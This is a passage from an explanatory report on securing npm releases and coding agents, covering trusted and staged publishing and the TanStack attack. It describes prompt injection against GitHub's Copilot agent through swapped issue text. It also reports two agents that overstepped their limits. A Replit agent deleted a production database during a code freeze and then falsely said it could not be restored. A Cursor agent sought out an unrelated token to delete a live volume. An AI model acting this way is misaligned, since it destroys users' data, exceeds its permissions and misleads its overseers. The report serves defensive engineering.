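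Unlike Agentic Workflows, GitHub's Copilot coding agent, launched in May 2025, pushes code to a branch itself after a maintainer assigns it an issue. Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes a flaw in that arrangement. An attacker could open a harmless issue, wait for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot, and immediately replace the text, so that Copilot received instructions the maintainer had not approved. The attacker could then restore the original text within seconds.

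| | Agentic Workflows | Copilot coding agent | Anthropic's claude-code-action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Whoever triggers the team's chosen event and passes the role check | A person who assigns it an issue | By default, people with write access |
| Where credentials are | Mostly in containers outside the agent's | In the agent's environment, where Guan's attack reached keys and tokens | In the agent's job, including a token that can write code |
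| What writes to the repository | A separate job, after the agent exits | The agent | The agent |
| Main check on a code change | Declared limits and a detector before the write, then any review the team requires | Review of the pull request after the push | The agent's tool permissions, then any review the team requires |

Delaying writes until the agent exits makes it less useful for some coding tasks. When the agent asks to open a pull request, it learns only that GitHub has recorded the request. If the patch later conflicts with new commits or fails the tests, the agent has already exited, so a person or a new run has to deal with the problem. An agent that can push its own code can read the test results and try again in the same session.

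## How npm limits who can publish a package

GitHub's controls limit what an agent or a job can do in a repository, but npm has its own rules on who can release a package. Pipelines have traditionally logged in to npm with a publish token, which works like a password. Anyone who has the token can upload new versions of the packages it covers, from any computer and without access to the source code on GitHub. A thief can download the current version, add a few lines of code and publish the modified package under the project's name.

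A malicious release spreads quickly because most users let npm choose the version. If a user doesn't name a version, npm installs the one tagged `latest`, and it gives a new release that tag by default. Until version 12 of its command-line program, npm also ran a package's install scripts automatically, so a malicious release could take over a machine before anybody had used the package. Version 12, released in July 2026, runs only the install scripts a project has allowed. Malicious code elsewhere in the package still runs when a program loads it.

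In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used credentials stolen from one maintainer to infect further npm packages. SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks* reports 195 compromised packages and more than 500 malicious versions. GitHub, which owns npm, has since restricted what a token can do and added ways to publish without one.

### Shorter lives and fewer powers for tokens

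GitHub first shortened the lifetime of new npm tokens with write access. Under the rules in GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025), these tokens expire after seven days by default, down from 30, and after 90 days at most, where there had been no limit. The rules took effect in October 2025, but existing tokens kept their old expiry dates.

If the intruder took Cline's token during the suspicious nightly runs around the start of February, about two weeks passed before the malicious release. A seven-day token would have expired by then, but a 90-day token could still have worked.

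GitHub then abolished classic tokens, an older type that gave broad access to a maintainer's account. It revoked the last of them on December 9, 2025. Two types of credential took their place:

- A session token, which a maintainer gets by logging in from a terminal. It lasted two hours at first, but so many people complained that npm extended it to twelve within days.
- A granular access token, which a maintainer can limit to certain packages and which automated pipelines can use.

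*npm to Implement Staged Publishing After Turbulent Shift Off Classic Tokens* (Gooding, 2026) describes the change as hard on maintainers. The command-line tools for managing granular tokens arrived on the same day that classic tokens stopped working, and error messages often left it unclear which token had failed.

npm can require a second factor, such as a passkey or a one-time code, before it accepts a release. A pipeline can't provide one, so npm lets maintainers create granular tokens that skip this check. Until the summer of 2026, anyone holding such a token could also manage the account. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) explains that a thief could have used it to create more tokens or add another maintainer, and so kept access after the owner revoked the stolen token.

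These tokens can no longer make such changes, which now require a person with a second factor. They can still publish, but GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the approximate date when that will end. After that, a token that skips the second factor will be able to read private packages and upload a release for approval, but not make the release public.

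### Trusted publishing, step by step

npm introduced trusted publishing in July 2025. It applies the OIDC exchange that a deploy job uses with a cloud provider to the registry, so the pipeline needs no stored publish token. The maintainer registers a workflow on the package's settings page, and npm accepts releases from that workflow. For the example package, the registration would look like this:

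| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Organization or user | `acme` |
| Repository | `shop` |
| Workflow filename | `release.yml` |
| Environment (optional) | `npm` |
| Allowed actions | Upload for approval only |

npm does not check these entries when the maintainer saves them, so a misspelt filename shows up only when a release fails. npm's *Trusted publishers* describes what happens when the workflow runs:

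1. The publish job, which has the `id-token: write` permission, gets an OIDC token from GitHub.
2. The npm program notices that it is running in a pipeline and presents this token to the registry before it tries any stored one.
3. The registry verifies the token and compares its claims with the registration. The repository, the workflow filename and, if the maintainer entered one, the environment must all match.
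4. If they do, the registry issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes and allows only the actions the maintainer selected.
5. The npm program uploads the package. If both the repository and the package are public, npm also publishes a provenance attestation.

Since October 2026, the npm registry has also rejected OIDC tokens from runs triggered by a comment on an issue or pull request, as it already did for runs triggered by pull_request_target. An outsider can start both kinds of run.

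The registration has no field for a branch. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an attacker with a maintainer's account published more than 30 of Red Hat's packages from throwaway branches, using a counterfeit copy of the release workflow. The example team closes this gap by registering the `npm` environment and configuring it on GitHub to accept jobs only from main.

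If release.yml calls a reusable workflow that contains the publish command, npm checks the name of release.yml, the calling file. Releases will fail if a maintainer registers the reusable workflow's file instead.

npm's documentation states that these short-lived credentials "cannot be extracted or reused", which is too strong, because any code in the publish job can request an OIDC token and use it until it expires. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* is more careful, and tells maintainers to "treat your Trusted Publishers as if they are API tokens". By that rule, a team that wouldn't give an agent its publish token shouldn't let the agent run code in the publish job either.

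Once a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, npm accepts releases from the registered workflow but still accepts releases made with a token, so a forgotten token remains as dangerous as before. To block them, the maintainer has to choose a separate setting, "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens", and should then revoke the tokens that nobody needs. A project that depends on private packages will still need a token to install them, because trusted publishing covers only releases. npm recommends a read-only token for this.

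### The publish job in the example

With the registration in place, the publish job in release.yml needs only a few steps:

```yaml
  publish:
    needs: build
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: npm                  # waits for a maintainer
    permissions:
      id-token: write
    steps:
      - uses: actions/download-artifact@v5
        with:
          name: npm-package
      - uses: actions/setup-node@v6
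        with:
          package-manager-cache: false
          node-version: 24
      - run: npm stage publish ./shop.tgz   # needs npm 11.15.0 or later
```

The last line uses `npm stage publish`, which queues the release, instead of `npm publish`, which would make it available immediately.

npm's own sample workflow is riskier. It turns off caching, but it builds, tests and publishes in a single job, so the dependencies' code runs where it can obtain a publishing credential. PyPI's guide recommends the arrangement in the example, where a publishing job only retrieves the finished files and uploads them.

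### How PyPI does it

PyPI launched trusted publishing in 2023, two years before npm. The exchange is nearly the same, and the resulting credential lasts 15 minutes, according to PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details*. That credential works for every project that has registered the workflow. This suits a team that releases several packages together, but one hijacked job could publish all of them.

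| | npm | PyPI |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a new package | The package must exist before a maintainer can register a workflow | A maintainer can register a workflow for a project that does not exist yet |
| Check of a permanent ID on GitHub | From the first release with a new registration | From the moment of registration, for the repository's owner |
| Recommended place for a person's approval | The registry's own queue | A required reviewer on the GitHub environment |

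PyPI registers workflows to projects, not to people. When a maintainer leaves, the workflows they registered can still publish until someone removes them, so PyPI advises teams to review the list each time.

PyPI's protection is weaker on GitLab. GitLab's token identifies the pipeline's main file but not the job, so any job in that pipeline can obtain a publishing credential. PyPI also checks only the name of a GitLab user or group, which a stranger could take over if the original owner deleted it.

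Use of trusted publishing has grown on PyPI. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) reports that about 45,000 projects had set it up. Maintainers used it for about 10% of the 241,000 files they uploaded in February 2024 and over 25% of the 377,000 they uploaded in October 2025, so the number of files uploaded this way grew roughly fourfold. Most uploads still relied on some other credential. These are shares of files, not projects, and a project that builds for many kinds of computer uploads many files per release. There seems to be no comparable public figure for npm.

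### SlugFest: trust in a name that somebody else could take

Trusted publishing removes the stored token, but the registry must then correctly identify the repository. Until October 2026, npm could accept a stranger's repository as the maintainer's. Researchers at Bloom Security found the flaw and named it SlugFest, after "slug", the term for a repository's `owner/repository` address.

Suppose acme registered `acme/shop` as a trusted publisher but never released from it, perhaps because the maintainer kept publishing from a laptop. If the organization later gave up its name, a stranger could recreate `acme/shop`, as in an attack on a cloud role, and add a workflow file called release.yml. npm would then accept the stranger's release.

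The stranger would not need to steal anything. The release would also carry a valid provenance attestation that correctly names `acme/shop` as the source, so a user who knew the project by its old address might see nothing wrong.

GitHub gives each repository and owner a permanent ID number and includes both numbers in its OIDC tokens. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that npm ignored these numbers until the first successful release from a repository. The flaw therefore affected only unused registrations whose old address an attacker could claim.

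This risk was already known. PyPI checks the owner's ID to prevent this kind of takeover, and Larson warns in a guide for registries, published by the Open Source Security Foundation, that the generic claims in an OIDC token are not enough to identify a publisher. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced permanent IDs in the subjects of its tokens to address the same weakness for cloud accounts.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, puts their combined downloads at over a million a month, an average of only several hundred per package. The researchers carried out the full attack on their own package and repositories. They excluded addresses that GitHub blocks from reuse because people had cloned the repository more than 100 times in the week before its owner renamed or closed the account. Golan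 Myers, one of the researchers, said it was unknown whether anybody had exploited the flaw.

Bloom reported the flaw on June 6, 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on July 8 and did not answer six later messages. GitHub announced the fix on October 2. A new registration now expires unless the workflow completes a release within 48 hours, and the first release ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say whether it had also done this for registrations used before the change.

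The fix leaves a new registration dependent on a name for up to two days. An attacker would have to take over the name in that time, which is unlikely unless the maintainer has registered one that nobody holds. The two-day deadline inconveniences teams that set up publishing well before they release.

Bloom links the flaw to coding agents because agents install many packages that no person has looked at. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports Bloom's estimates that agents in the organizations Bloom monitors install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against such installs, and its figures do not show how many of the packages were harmful. They do make it more plausible that an agent on a maintainer's laptop could install a little-used package that has been hijacked,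 and that the package's code could then look for a credential that publishes a popular one.

### Staged publishing

On May 22, 2026, GitHub added a step between the upload and the release. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue in which a new version waits, where users cannot install it, until a maintainer approves it. For the example package, a release now goes like this:

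1. The publish job uploads the finished package with `npm stage publish`. This needs no second factor, so the pipeline can run unattended.
2. npm scans the package for malware. Since September, a maintainer cannot approve it until the scan is complete.
3. A maintainer inspects the release on npm's website or in a terminal, and can download the exact file that users would get.
4. The maintainer approves or rejects it, and npm asks for a second factor in either case.

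A pipeline cannot carry out the last step because, according to npm's command reference, the short-lived credentials from trusted publishing work for uploading a release but not for approving one.

The example team already has a maintainer approve the publish job on GitHub before it starts. At that point the job hasn't uploaded anything, and anyone with administrator rights over the repository can remove the approval requirement. On npm, the maintainer approves a particular file, and an attacker who controls the whole GitHub repository still can't give that approval.

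Staging protects a package only if nobody can bypass it. Each trusted publisher can be set to upload packages for approval but not publish them directly. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), this became the default for registrations made after September 3, 2026. Registrations from before May 20 still allow direct publishing, so a team that adopted trusted publishing early has to change its setup to block it.

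The September update also lets a package have up to ten trusted publishers. npm accepts a release if it matches any one of them, so a strict registration does not restrict a looser one. Suppose a team lets its nightly workflow publish directly, to avoid approving a build every night, and makes its production workflow stage-only. A registration cannot limit which versions a workflow may publish, so someone who gained control of the nightly job could publish a production version without approval, and Cline's problem could recur. Publishing nightly builds under a separate package name avoids this.

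Teams that used trusted publishing for everything else used to need a stored token to move a tag such as `latest` from one version to another, for instance to undo a bad release. GitHub's *Opt-in dist-tag permissions for npm trusted publishing* (2026) describes a permission that lets a trusted publisher move tags if the maintainer turns it on. Tag changes made with this permission bypass the approval queue, so a hijacked job could point `latest` at an old version with a known security hole, although it could not use the permission to release new code.

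### What an agent can prepare and what it cannot finish

Suppose a developer asks an agent in a terminal to prepare the next version of the example package. The agent can fix the remaining bugs, raise the version number, write the release notes and open a pull request. After a colleague merges it and a maintainer starts the publish job, the new version enters the queue. If the developer has logged in to npm, the agent can also download the queued file, compare it with the previous version and summarize the differences for the maintainer. The agent can't approve the release without a second factor.

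The credential the agent finds determines what else it could do. The table is based on npm's command reference and assumes that the package's settings still allow tokens.

| Credential within the agent's reach | Upload to the queue | Publish directly | Approve a waiting release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granular token that skips the second factor | Yes | Yes, until about January 2027 | Only with a second factor |
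| Ordinary granular token | Yes | Only with a second factor | Only with a second factor |
| A maintainer's login session | Yes | Only with a second factor | Only with a second factor |
| Credential from a stage-only trusted publisher | Yes | No | No |

The kind of token in the first row is the one to eliminate now, because an agent that finds one in a configuration file can publish on its own. This could happen because a stranger has misled the agent or because it has misunderstood its task. In the other rows, the agent can at worst fill the queue with releases nobody asked for.

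This protection depends on keeping the second factor out of the agent's session, but some teams have users give it to the agent. Remix, a web framework, has written instructions for coding agents on creating a new npm package. *Publish placeholder package*, the copy on SkillsMP, tells the agent to ask the user for a one-time code when npm requires one, then include it in the publish command. A person still supplies the code, but the agent decides which command to use it for. npm also accepts a one-time code with the approval command, so a misled agent could ask for a code for one purpose and use it to approve something else.

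Passkeys make phishing harder because the user confirms the login on a device and has no code to give away. A passkey also works only with the genuine website. In 2025 GitHub stopped letting npm users set up new authenticator apps that generate codes, though existing ones still work for now.

GitHub recommends that the maintainer approve releases from a trusted device. If an agent works on the maintainer's laptop with a shell and an open browser, a phone or second computer is better for reviewing and approving a release. On the laptop, the agent or malicious code in a package it installed could alter what the maintainer sees before confirming.

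### First releases and projects with many packages

Early critics of trusted publishing complained that it could not publish a package for the first time. A maintainer registers the workflow on the package's settings page, which doesn't exist until the package does, so teams first published an empty version by hand or with a token. Remix's *Publish Placeholder Package* publishes these placeholders, which is why its agent needs the one-time code.

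npm has since made this less awkward. According to npm's *Staged publishing*, a maintainer can now stage a package that doesn't exist yet. npm reserves the name with a public placeholder, numbered `0.0.0-stage`, and keeps the real contents in the queue. Somebody still has to make that first upload with a login or a token, and then register the workflow. The documentation does not say whether uploading a release to the queue is enough to meet the new 48-hour deadline, so a team with a stage-only registration would do well to approve its first release within two days.

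Adam Jones, a developer whom Gooding quotes, pointed out in late 2025 that a maintainer with hundreds of packages had to register a workflow for each one on npm's website. The alternative, short-lived tokens, meant repeatedly replacing a secret in each repository. In February 2026, GitHub introduced a command that registers workflows for many packages at once (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026).

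Staged publishing then drew the same complaint, because some repositories release dozens of packages together and each needed its own approval. npm is gradually introducing batches, which let a maintainer approve up to 100 packages with one second-factor check. If one package in a batch fails, npm does not withdraw the others, so users may temporarily get a mix of old and new packages that don't work together. Batches also make it easier to approve a package without looking at it, since the maintainer can confirm up to 100 names at once.

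### Does an approval need a careful maintainer?

Khan, who found the flaw in Cline's pipeline, urged everyone who publishes to npm to turn on staged publishing immediately. Other developers were less enthusiastic. InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available, Adding a Human Approval Step* quotes one who called it a "band aid" and another who said it helps only "if maintainers actually use it". npm requires someone to approve each release, but that person doesn't have to open the package first. Any maintainer with publish access can approve, so on a project with one maintainer, the same person writes the code, starts the release and approves it.

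Staging offers some protection even when a maintainer approves releases without reading the changes. The intruder who published a Cline release at night with stolen credentials relied on nobody having to approve it. With staging, the release would have waited in the queue, and a maintainer who wasn't planning one would have had good reason to ask where it came from. The danger is greater when a malicious change is part of a release the maintainer expects, because the version number and notes look right and only a comparison of the contents would reveal the problem.

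A team can make that comparison part of its routine. The JavaScript library nuqs now releases in three phases: draft, validate and finalize. In the draft phase, a maintainer starts a workflow that determines the version number, runs the full test suite, stages the package and drafts the release notes. The workflow then ends instead of waiting for approval, because the library's author had left one version in the queue for a month and did not want a machine to sit idle that long.

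The OpenJS Foundation, which supports Node.js and other JavaScript projects, doubted that pipelines should publish important packages at all. Its *Publishing securely on npm* rates publishing from a maintainer's own computer, with a strong second factor, as the safest method for critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers. This method has fewer hidden parts than a pipeline, and npm's records show who published. One of the foundation's objections was that trusted publishing let a pipeline publish without a second factor, which staged publishing has since addressed.

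The advice also depends on the maintainer's laptop being safe. The newsletter Adventures in Nodeland describes a campaign in which attackers tried to persuade maintainers of popular packages to install fake review software. A coding agent with a shell adds to the risk because it can run a stranger's code on the same laptop. A package built on a laptop also lacks a provenance attestation. Teams that use agents seem better off building in a pipeline and approving releases from a separate device, though a small project whose maintainer keeps agents off the release machine could reasonably decide otherwise.

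Nicholas Zakas, who created the code-checking tool ESLint, argues that GitHub has focused too much on credentials. Some will always leak, he says, so npm should look for suspicious releases the way credit card companies look for suspicious purchases. Gooding lists several of his suggestions, such as asking for more proof when a release comes from an unusual place. Another is to let maintainers add install scripts only in a major version, when users expect large changes. That rule would have blocked the unauthorized release of Cline, a minor version whose only change was an added install script.

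## TanStack: a short-lived publish credential misused inside the release job

TanStack released its JavaScript libraries through trusted publishing, which needs no stored npm token. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes without stealing an npm token or modifying the publish workflow. *CVE-2026-45321* (NVD, 2026), the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, records that npm accepted the releases through the project's genuine trusted-publisher link.

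The attack began with a pwn request, in which a privileged workflow builds an outsider's code, and did not need an AI agent. TanStack found that the attacker had made up the "claude" identity listed as the malicious commit's author. The incident is still a good test of job-scoped credentials, because hostile code inside a job can use the job's credentials whether it came from a pull request, a dependency or an agent.

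### From a pull request to npm

Tanner Linsley, who created TanStack, published an account the same day, which traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces. It gives these times for May 11:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:49 | An outsider opens a pull request, and a workflow that measures package size starts automatically |
| 11:11 | The attacker adds the malicious commit, and the workflow builds it |
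| 11:29 | The run saves altered dependency files in the repository's shared cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 and 19:16 | A maintainer merges two unrelated changes, and each merge starts a release run that loads the altered files |
| 19:20 and 19:26 | npm receives two malicious versions of each package |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |
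| 21:30 | TanStack has found the entry point and cleared its caches |

The first boundary to fail separated an outsider's code from the privileges of TanStack's own repository. TanStack's ordinary tests ran on `pull_request`, and GitHub held them for a maintainer to approve the new contributor, which never happened. The size check ran on `pull_request_target`, which skips that approval, so the riskier workflow started immediately.

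The size check's author had seen the danger and split the work into two jobs. One built the outsider's code with read-only permissions, and the other posted the result as a comment. But a job's permissions did not cover the cache, so the read-only job could still write to it. SafeDep's *Cache Poisoning Through pull_request_target* adds that the release workflow used the same shared setup action as the size check and looked for its dependencies under the same cache name. The shared cache broke the second boundary, between a job that anyone could start and the release run.

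By the time of the release, the pull request was closed and showed no changed files. The two changes the maintainer merged that evening were harmless, so reviewing them more carefully would have revealed nothing.

The third boundary should have separated the code in the release run from the right to publish. TanStack's workflow built, tested and published in the same job, which had the `id-token: write` permission. The altered files ran during the build and tests, obtained the job's OIDC token and used it to publish directly to npm. They also broke the tests, so the workflow skipped its own publish step and GitHub marked both runs as failed, but the malicious packages were already on npm by then.

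### Why the short lifetime did not help

npm's trusted-publishing credentials expire within minutes, which stops a thief from using them the next day. The TanStack attackers had no need to keep one. Their first packages reached npm about five minutes after the release run started, and the second run supplied a new credential for the second set. Shortening the lifetime further would have made little difference, because code inside a job can request another token for as long as the job runs.

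The credential correctly identified the job. npm checks which workflow a release comes from but not which step sent it, and it has no list of the versions a team means to publish. Linsley concluded that any code in the workflow could obtain the right to publish and that nobody reviewed individual releases.

One workflow could also publish dozens of packages. According to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), an attacker who controls a workflow can obtain publishing credentials for every package tied to its repository. The attackers compromised 42 of TanStack's 295 packages, but not the Query, Table and Form families, which have their own repositories. Dividing publish rights by repository therefore seems to have limited the damage, although the rights were not divided within the repository the attackers entered.

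The short lifetime did help with the cleanup. After TanStack cleared the caches and fixed the size check, the attackers had no npm token they could use to publish again, whereas Cline's intruder could still publish eight days after the company removed the vulnerable workflow.

### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The malicious packages carried valid provenance attestations that correctly identified TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. Such an attestation proves that a particular workflow run produced a package, but not that the run executed only the code the maintainers intended. It also gives no assurance that the source code is safe.

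A missing attestation can still expose an impostor or a stolen token. pnpm, an alternative to the npm program, has an optional setting that refuses a new version if it has weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested this rule against a census of npm malware advisories. It caught none of the 119 malicious versions, from 46 packages, that attackers had published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

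Those 119 are under 3% of the 4,229 malicious versions in the census. That suggests other routes, such as stolen credentials, remain far more common, and that trusted publishing is worth having. The low share is weaker evidence of how safe trusted publishing is, since many packages don't use it and so could not have been attacked this way.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a widely used standard for secure builds. The project behind it places npm's built-in provenance at Build Level 2 (SLSA, 2026), although some reports said TanStack's attestations met Level 3. Level 2 requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record of the build. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated, so that one build cannot plant files in a cache that another uses and no build can reach the secrets that sign its record. A build service that met the cache requirement would have stopped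 this attack before the release run.

On GitHub, a team can currently reach Level 3 by building through a shared reusable workflow instead of its own. According to SLSA, the team must then trust whoever controls that workflow. Level 3 also would not have prevented the original pwn request, which could have exposed other credentials.

The compromised TanStack packages came from the expected workflow, so checking their origin would not have helped users. An independent rebuild could have helped, because altered files in TanStack's cache can't affect a build that another organization runs from the same source on its own machines. Comparing the two packages would then show that they differ. This works best for projects whose builds produce identical output every time.

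SLSA also suggests an alert for packages published during failed runs, and estimates that this could have shortened the exposure by hours. That may be optimistic, because an outside researcher reported the attack half an hour after the first upload. Much of the remaining delay came from removing the packages. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack could only mark most versions as deprecated and wait for npm's staff to take them down. The alert would also miss a more careful attacker whose code didn't break the tests. Linsley says it was lucky that this code did, since otherwise the attack might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

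### Four remedies tested against the attack

If the release workflow had not loaded a cache, the altered files would not have reached it. TanStack disabled its caches after the attack. About six weeks later, GitHub introduced a limit on cache writes that would have blocked the same step without any action by TanStack. Neither measure stops a malicious dependency that a maintainer merges.

A separate publish job, as in the example repository, would have protected the third boundary. TanStack's altered files would have run in a build job without publish rights. Because those files broke the tests, the publish job would not have started.

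An attacker who kept the tests passing could still have altered the finished package before it reached the publish job, which would have uploaded it with a valid credential and attestation. But the attacker would have had to wait for a real release. If the publish job uploaded only the versions the team had planned, the attacker could not have published new versions of all 42 packages at will. This arrangement works best when the build job loads no cache that an outsider can alter.

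An approval rule on the release environment would have made the job wait for a maintainer. TanStack's release workflow started after every merge, including merges not meant to produce a release, so a maintainer who approved only planned releases would have left both runs waiting. The rule might have achieved little on a day when the team did plan a release, because approval of a job that both builds and publishes comes before any of the code has run, and the reviewer would have seen only two harmless changes. Approving a separate publish job is more useful because the finished package already exists and the reviewer can inspect it.

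Of the four, only staged publishing still protects users after hostile code has obtained the job's identity. If TanStack's registration had allowed staging only, npm would have rejected the direct uploads. The attackers could have staged their versions instead, but a maintainer would have found 84 unexpected versions in the queue, two for each package, and could have rejected them.

TanStack could not have relied on staged publishing, because GitHub made it generally available on May 22, eleven days after the attack. GitHub now says it stops a compromised pipeline from distributing malware. It protects only teams that use it, and it is less effective against a malicious change hidden in a release the maintainer expects.

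### What TanStack changed

TanStack restructured the size check on the day of the attack. It also pinned outside actions to exact commits and added checks on who owns the repository where a workflow runs. Masiero reports in *After cyberattacks* that it then removed pull_request_target from its pipelines, disabled its caches and stopped using text messages as a second factor for npm and GitHub.

The team replaced pull_request_target with workflow_run, which starts one workflow after another has finished. GitHub recommends this change, but workflow_run is not safe in itself. The second workflow can have more authority than the first, so it still should not execute anything an outsider supplied. When GitHub restricted cache access for certain triggers in June, it included chains of this kind.

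TanStack also planned to require an automated security check of its workflow files on every pull request and to let only core maintainers change those files. It planned to bring back caching in a form that loads files but does not save them automatically.

A more drastic proposal was to accept pull requests by invitation only. *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* (Anderson, 2026) quotes the team as saying that many of its own maintainers got started through open pull requests. The team also blamed GitHub for letting a cache silently connect outsiders' pull requests with the project's own branches. But Linsley had acknowledged that the danger of pull_request_target was well known and that TanStack had not audited its workflows for it.

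The measures Masiero and Anderson list mostly keep hostile code out of the release job. They do not include a separate publish job or approval of each release, though InfoQ mentions, in general terms, stricter controls on publishing. If TanStack still builds and publishes in one job, the credential could be misused by code in an infected dependency, as it was by code from the altered cache.

### How one missed credential exposed Grafana's code

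When somebody installed one of the malicious packages, it ran code that searched the machine for cloud, GitHub and npm credentials and tried to infect other packages that the victim maintained. According to SLSA, the wider campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, affected more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies affected. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code ran on the company's runners at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after the first package appeared on npm. Grafana replaced the credentials it believed the code had exposed, but missed one. On May 14, an intruder used an automated account called grafana-delivery-bot to make a malicious commit and began copying the company's repositories, including private ones. Grafana received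 a ransom demand the next day and refused to pay.

Grafana reverted the intruder's changes and found no access to customers' production systems. Mandiant, a security firm Grafana hired for an independent check, found no evidence of tampering in the code Grafana delivers to users. Grafana still had to suspend all its GitHub apps, scan 1,200 repositories and stop all but critical code changes for more than a week.

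A short-lived credential would probably have protected Grafana. The credential it missed still worked almost three days after the malware ran, but a job-scoped one would have expired by then. Grafana required each repository to switch to a token broker, a service that issues short-lived GitHub credentials with narrow permissions, before resuming normal work.

The malware also reached the devices of two OpenAI employees and took a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). Those repositories also held certificates that identify OpenAI's apps as genuine, so the company replaced the certificates and asked Mac users to update their apps. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials or altered its software.

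OpenAI had been rolling out a setting that stops computers from installing a package release until it reaches a minimum age, but the two devices did not have it yet. TanStack adopted the same measure after the attack. Santos-Grueiro reconstructed 41 malicious releases from twelve earlier incidents and found that a strict one-day wait would have blocked 36 of them. Since July, GitHub has applied a three-day wait by default in Dependabot, its tool for proposing dependency updates, with an exception for security fixes. Developers and agents that install packages directly bypass Dependabot, so they need the wait configured on their own machines.

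## Replit, PocketOS and Nx: agent sessions within reach of powerful credentials

The malware in the TanStack packages searched for credentials on every machine it reached. A coding agent in a general session can usually reach the same credentials, and it can do damage without an attacker. In two well-documented cases, an agent deleted a live database while working on a task that did not require it.

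### Replit: a code freeze that existed only as text

Replit is an online service where an agent builds apps from descriptions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-company community SaaStr, had spent nine days building there. It held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. According to SaaStr, he repeated this in eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. SaaStr also had not realized that the test and live versions of the app shared a database, so the agent could write to live data whenever it was testing.

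The agent's later messages to Lemkin included the claims that it had panicked when its queries returned nothing and that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he then recovered the data himself. The claim about panic deserves no more trust than the false one about recovery, because a model's account of its own behaviour is generated text and may not describe the cause.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". The company announced separate databases for development and production, easier recovery and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it.

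According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. It works on the development database, and Replit applies any schema changes to production when the user publishes the app. Before doing so, Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a copy with the changes applied, and waits for approval. An agent that ignored a code freeze today could still damage development data, but it could not directly delete production records.

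The agent could still propose a harmful change. If it renames a column and the user doesn't confirm the rename when publishing, Replit drops the data in the old column. The protection also covers only the production database that Replit manages. Some apps keep their live data with another provider and store the login in the Replit workspace, where the agent may be able to use it. Some older apps shared one database until June 2026 because copying an app also copied its database connection.

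### PocketOS: a token created to manage domain names

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes an incident on April 24, 2026 at PocketOS, the company he founded, which makes booking software for car rental companies. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk on which the hosting company Railway stores a service's data. It searched for an API token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The volume held production data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

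Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names, and says Railway never warned him that the token could do anything else. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that it had the widest scope the company offers.

| Type of Railway access | What it reaches | Could it have deleted the production volume? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all workspaces | Yes, this was the type the agent found |
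| Workspace token | One workspace | Yes, if the volume was in that workspace |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Only if it covered production |
| OAuth login | What the user agreed to | It depends on what the user agreed to |

Crane complained that Railway had no scoped tokens. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed, but admitted that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice clear. Both are partly right, because teams could limit a stored token to a workspace, project or environment, but Abdelwahab mentions no way to limit one to a single operation, such as managing domain names. A project token for staging should have blocked the deletion. A token for managing the live service's domain names would have needed production access, so it could presumably still have deleted the volume.

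Railway's API deleted volumes immediately and without requiring confirmation, while someone who deleted a volume in the web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. Railway's staff knew about this difference. After another customer lost a volume on April 13, an employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the documentation described such deletions as permanent. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API after the PocketOS deletion (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

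Crane believed the backups had been deleted with the volume, so he restored a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway recovered the database after Crane wrote his account, and Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Abdelwahab says the backups had only appeared to be missing, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The permanent loss Crane feared did not happen, but the missing data still disrupted his customers' business for a weekend.

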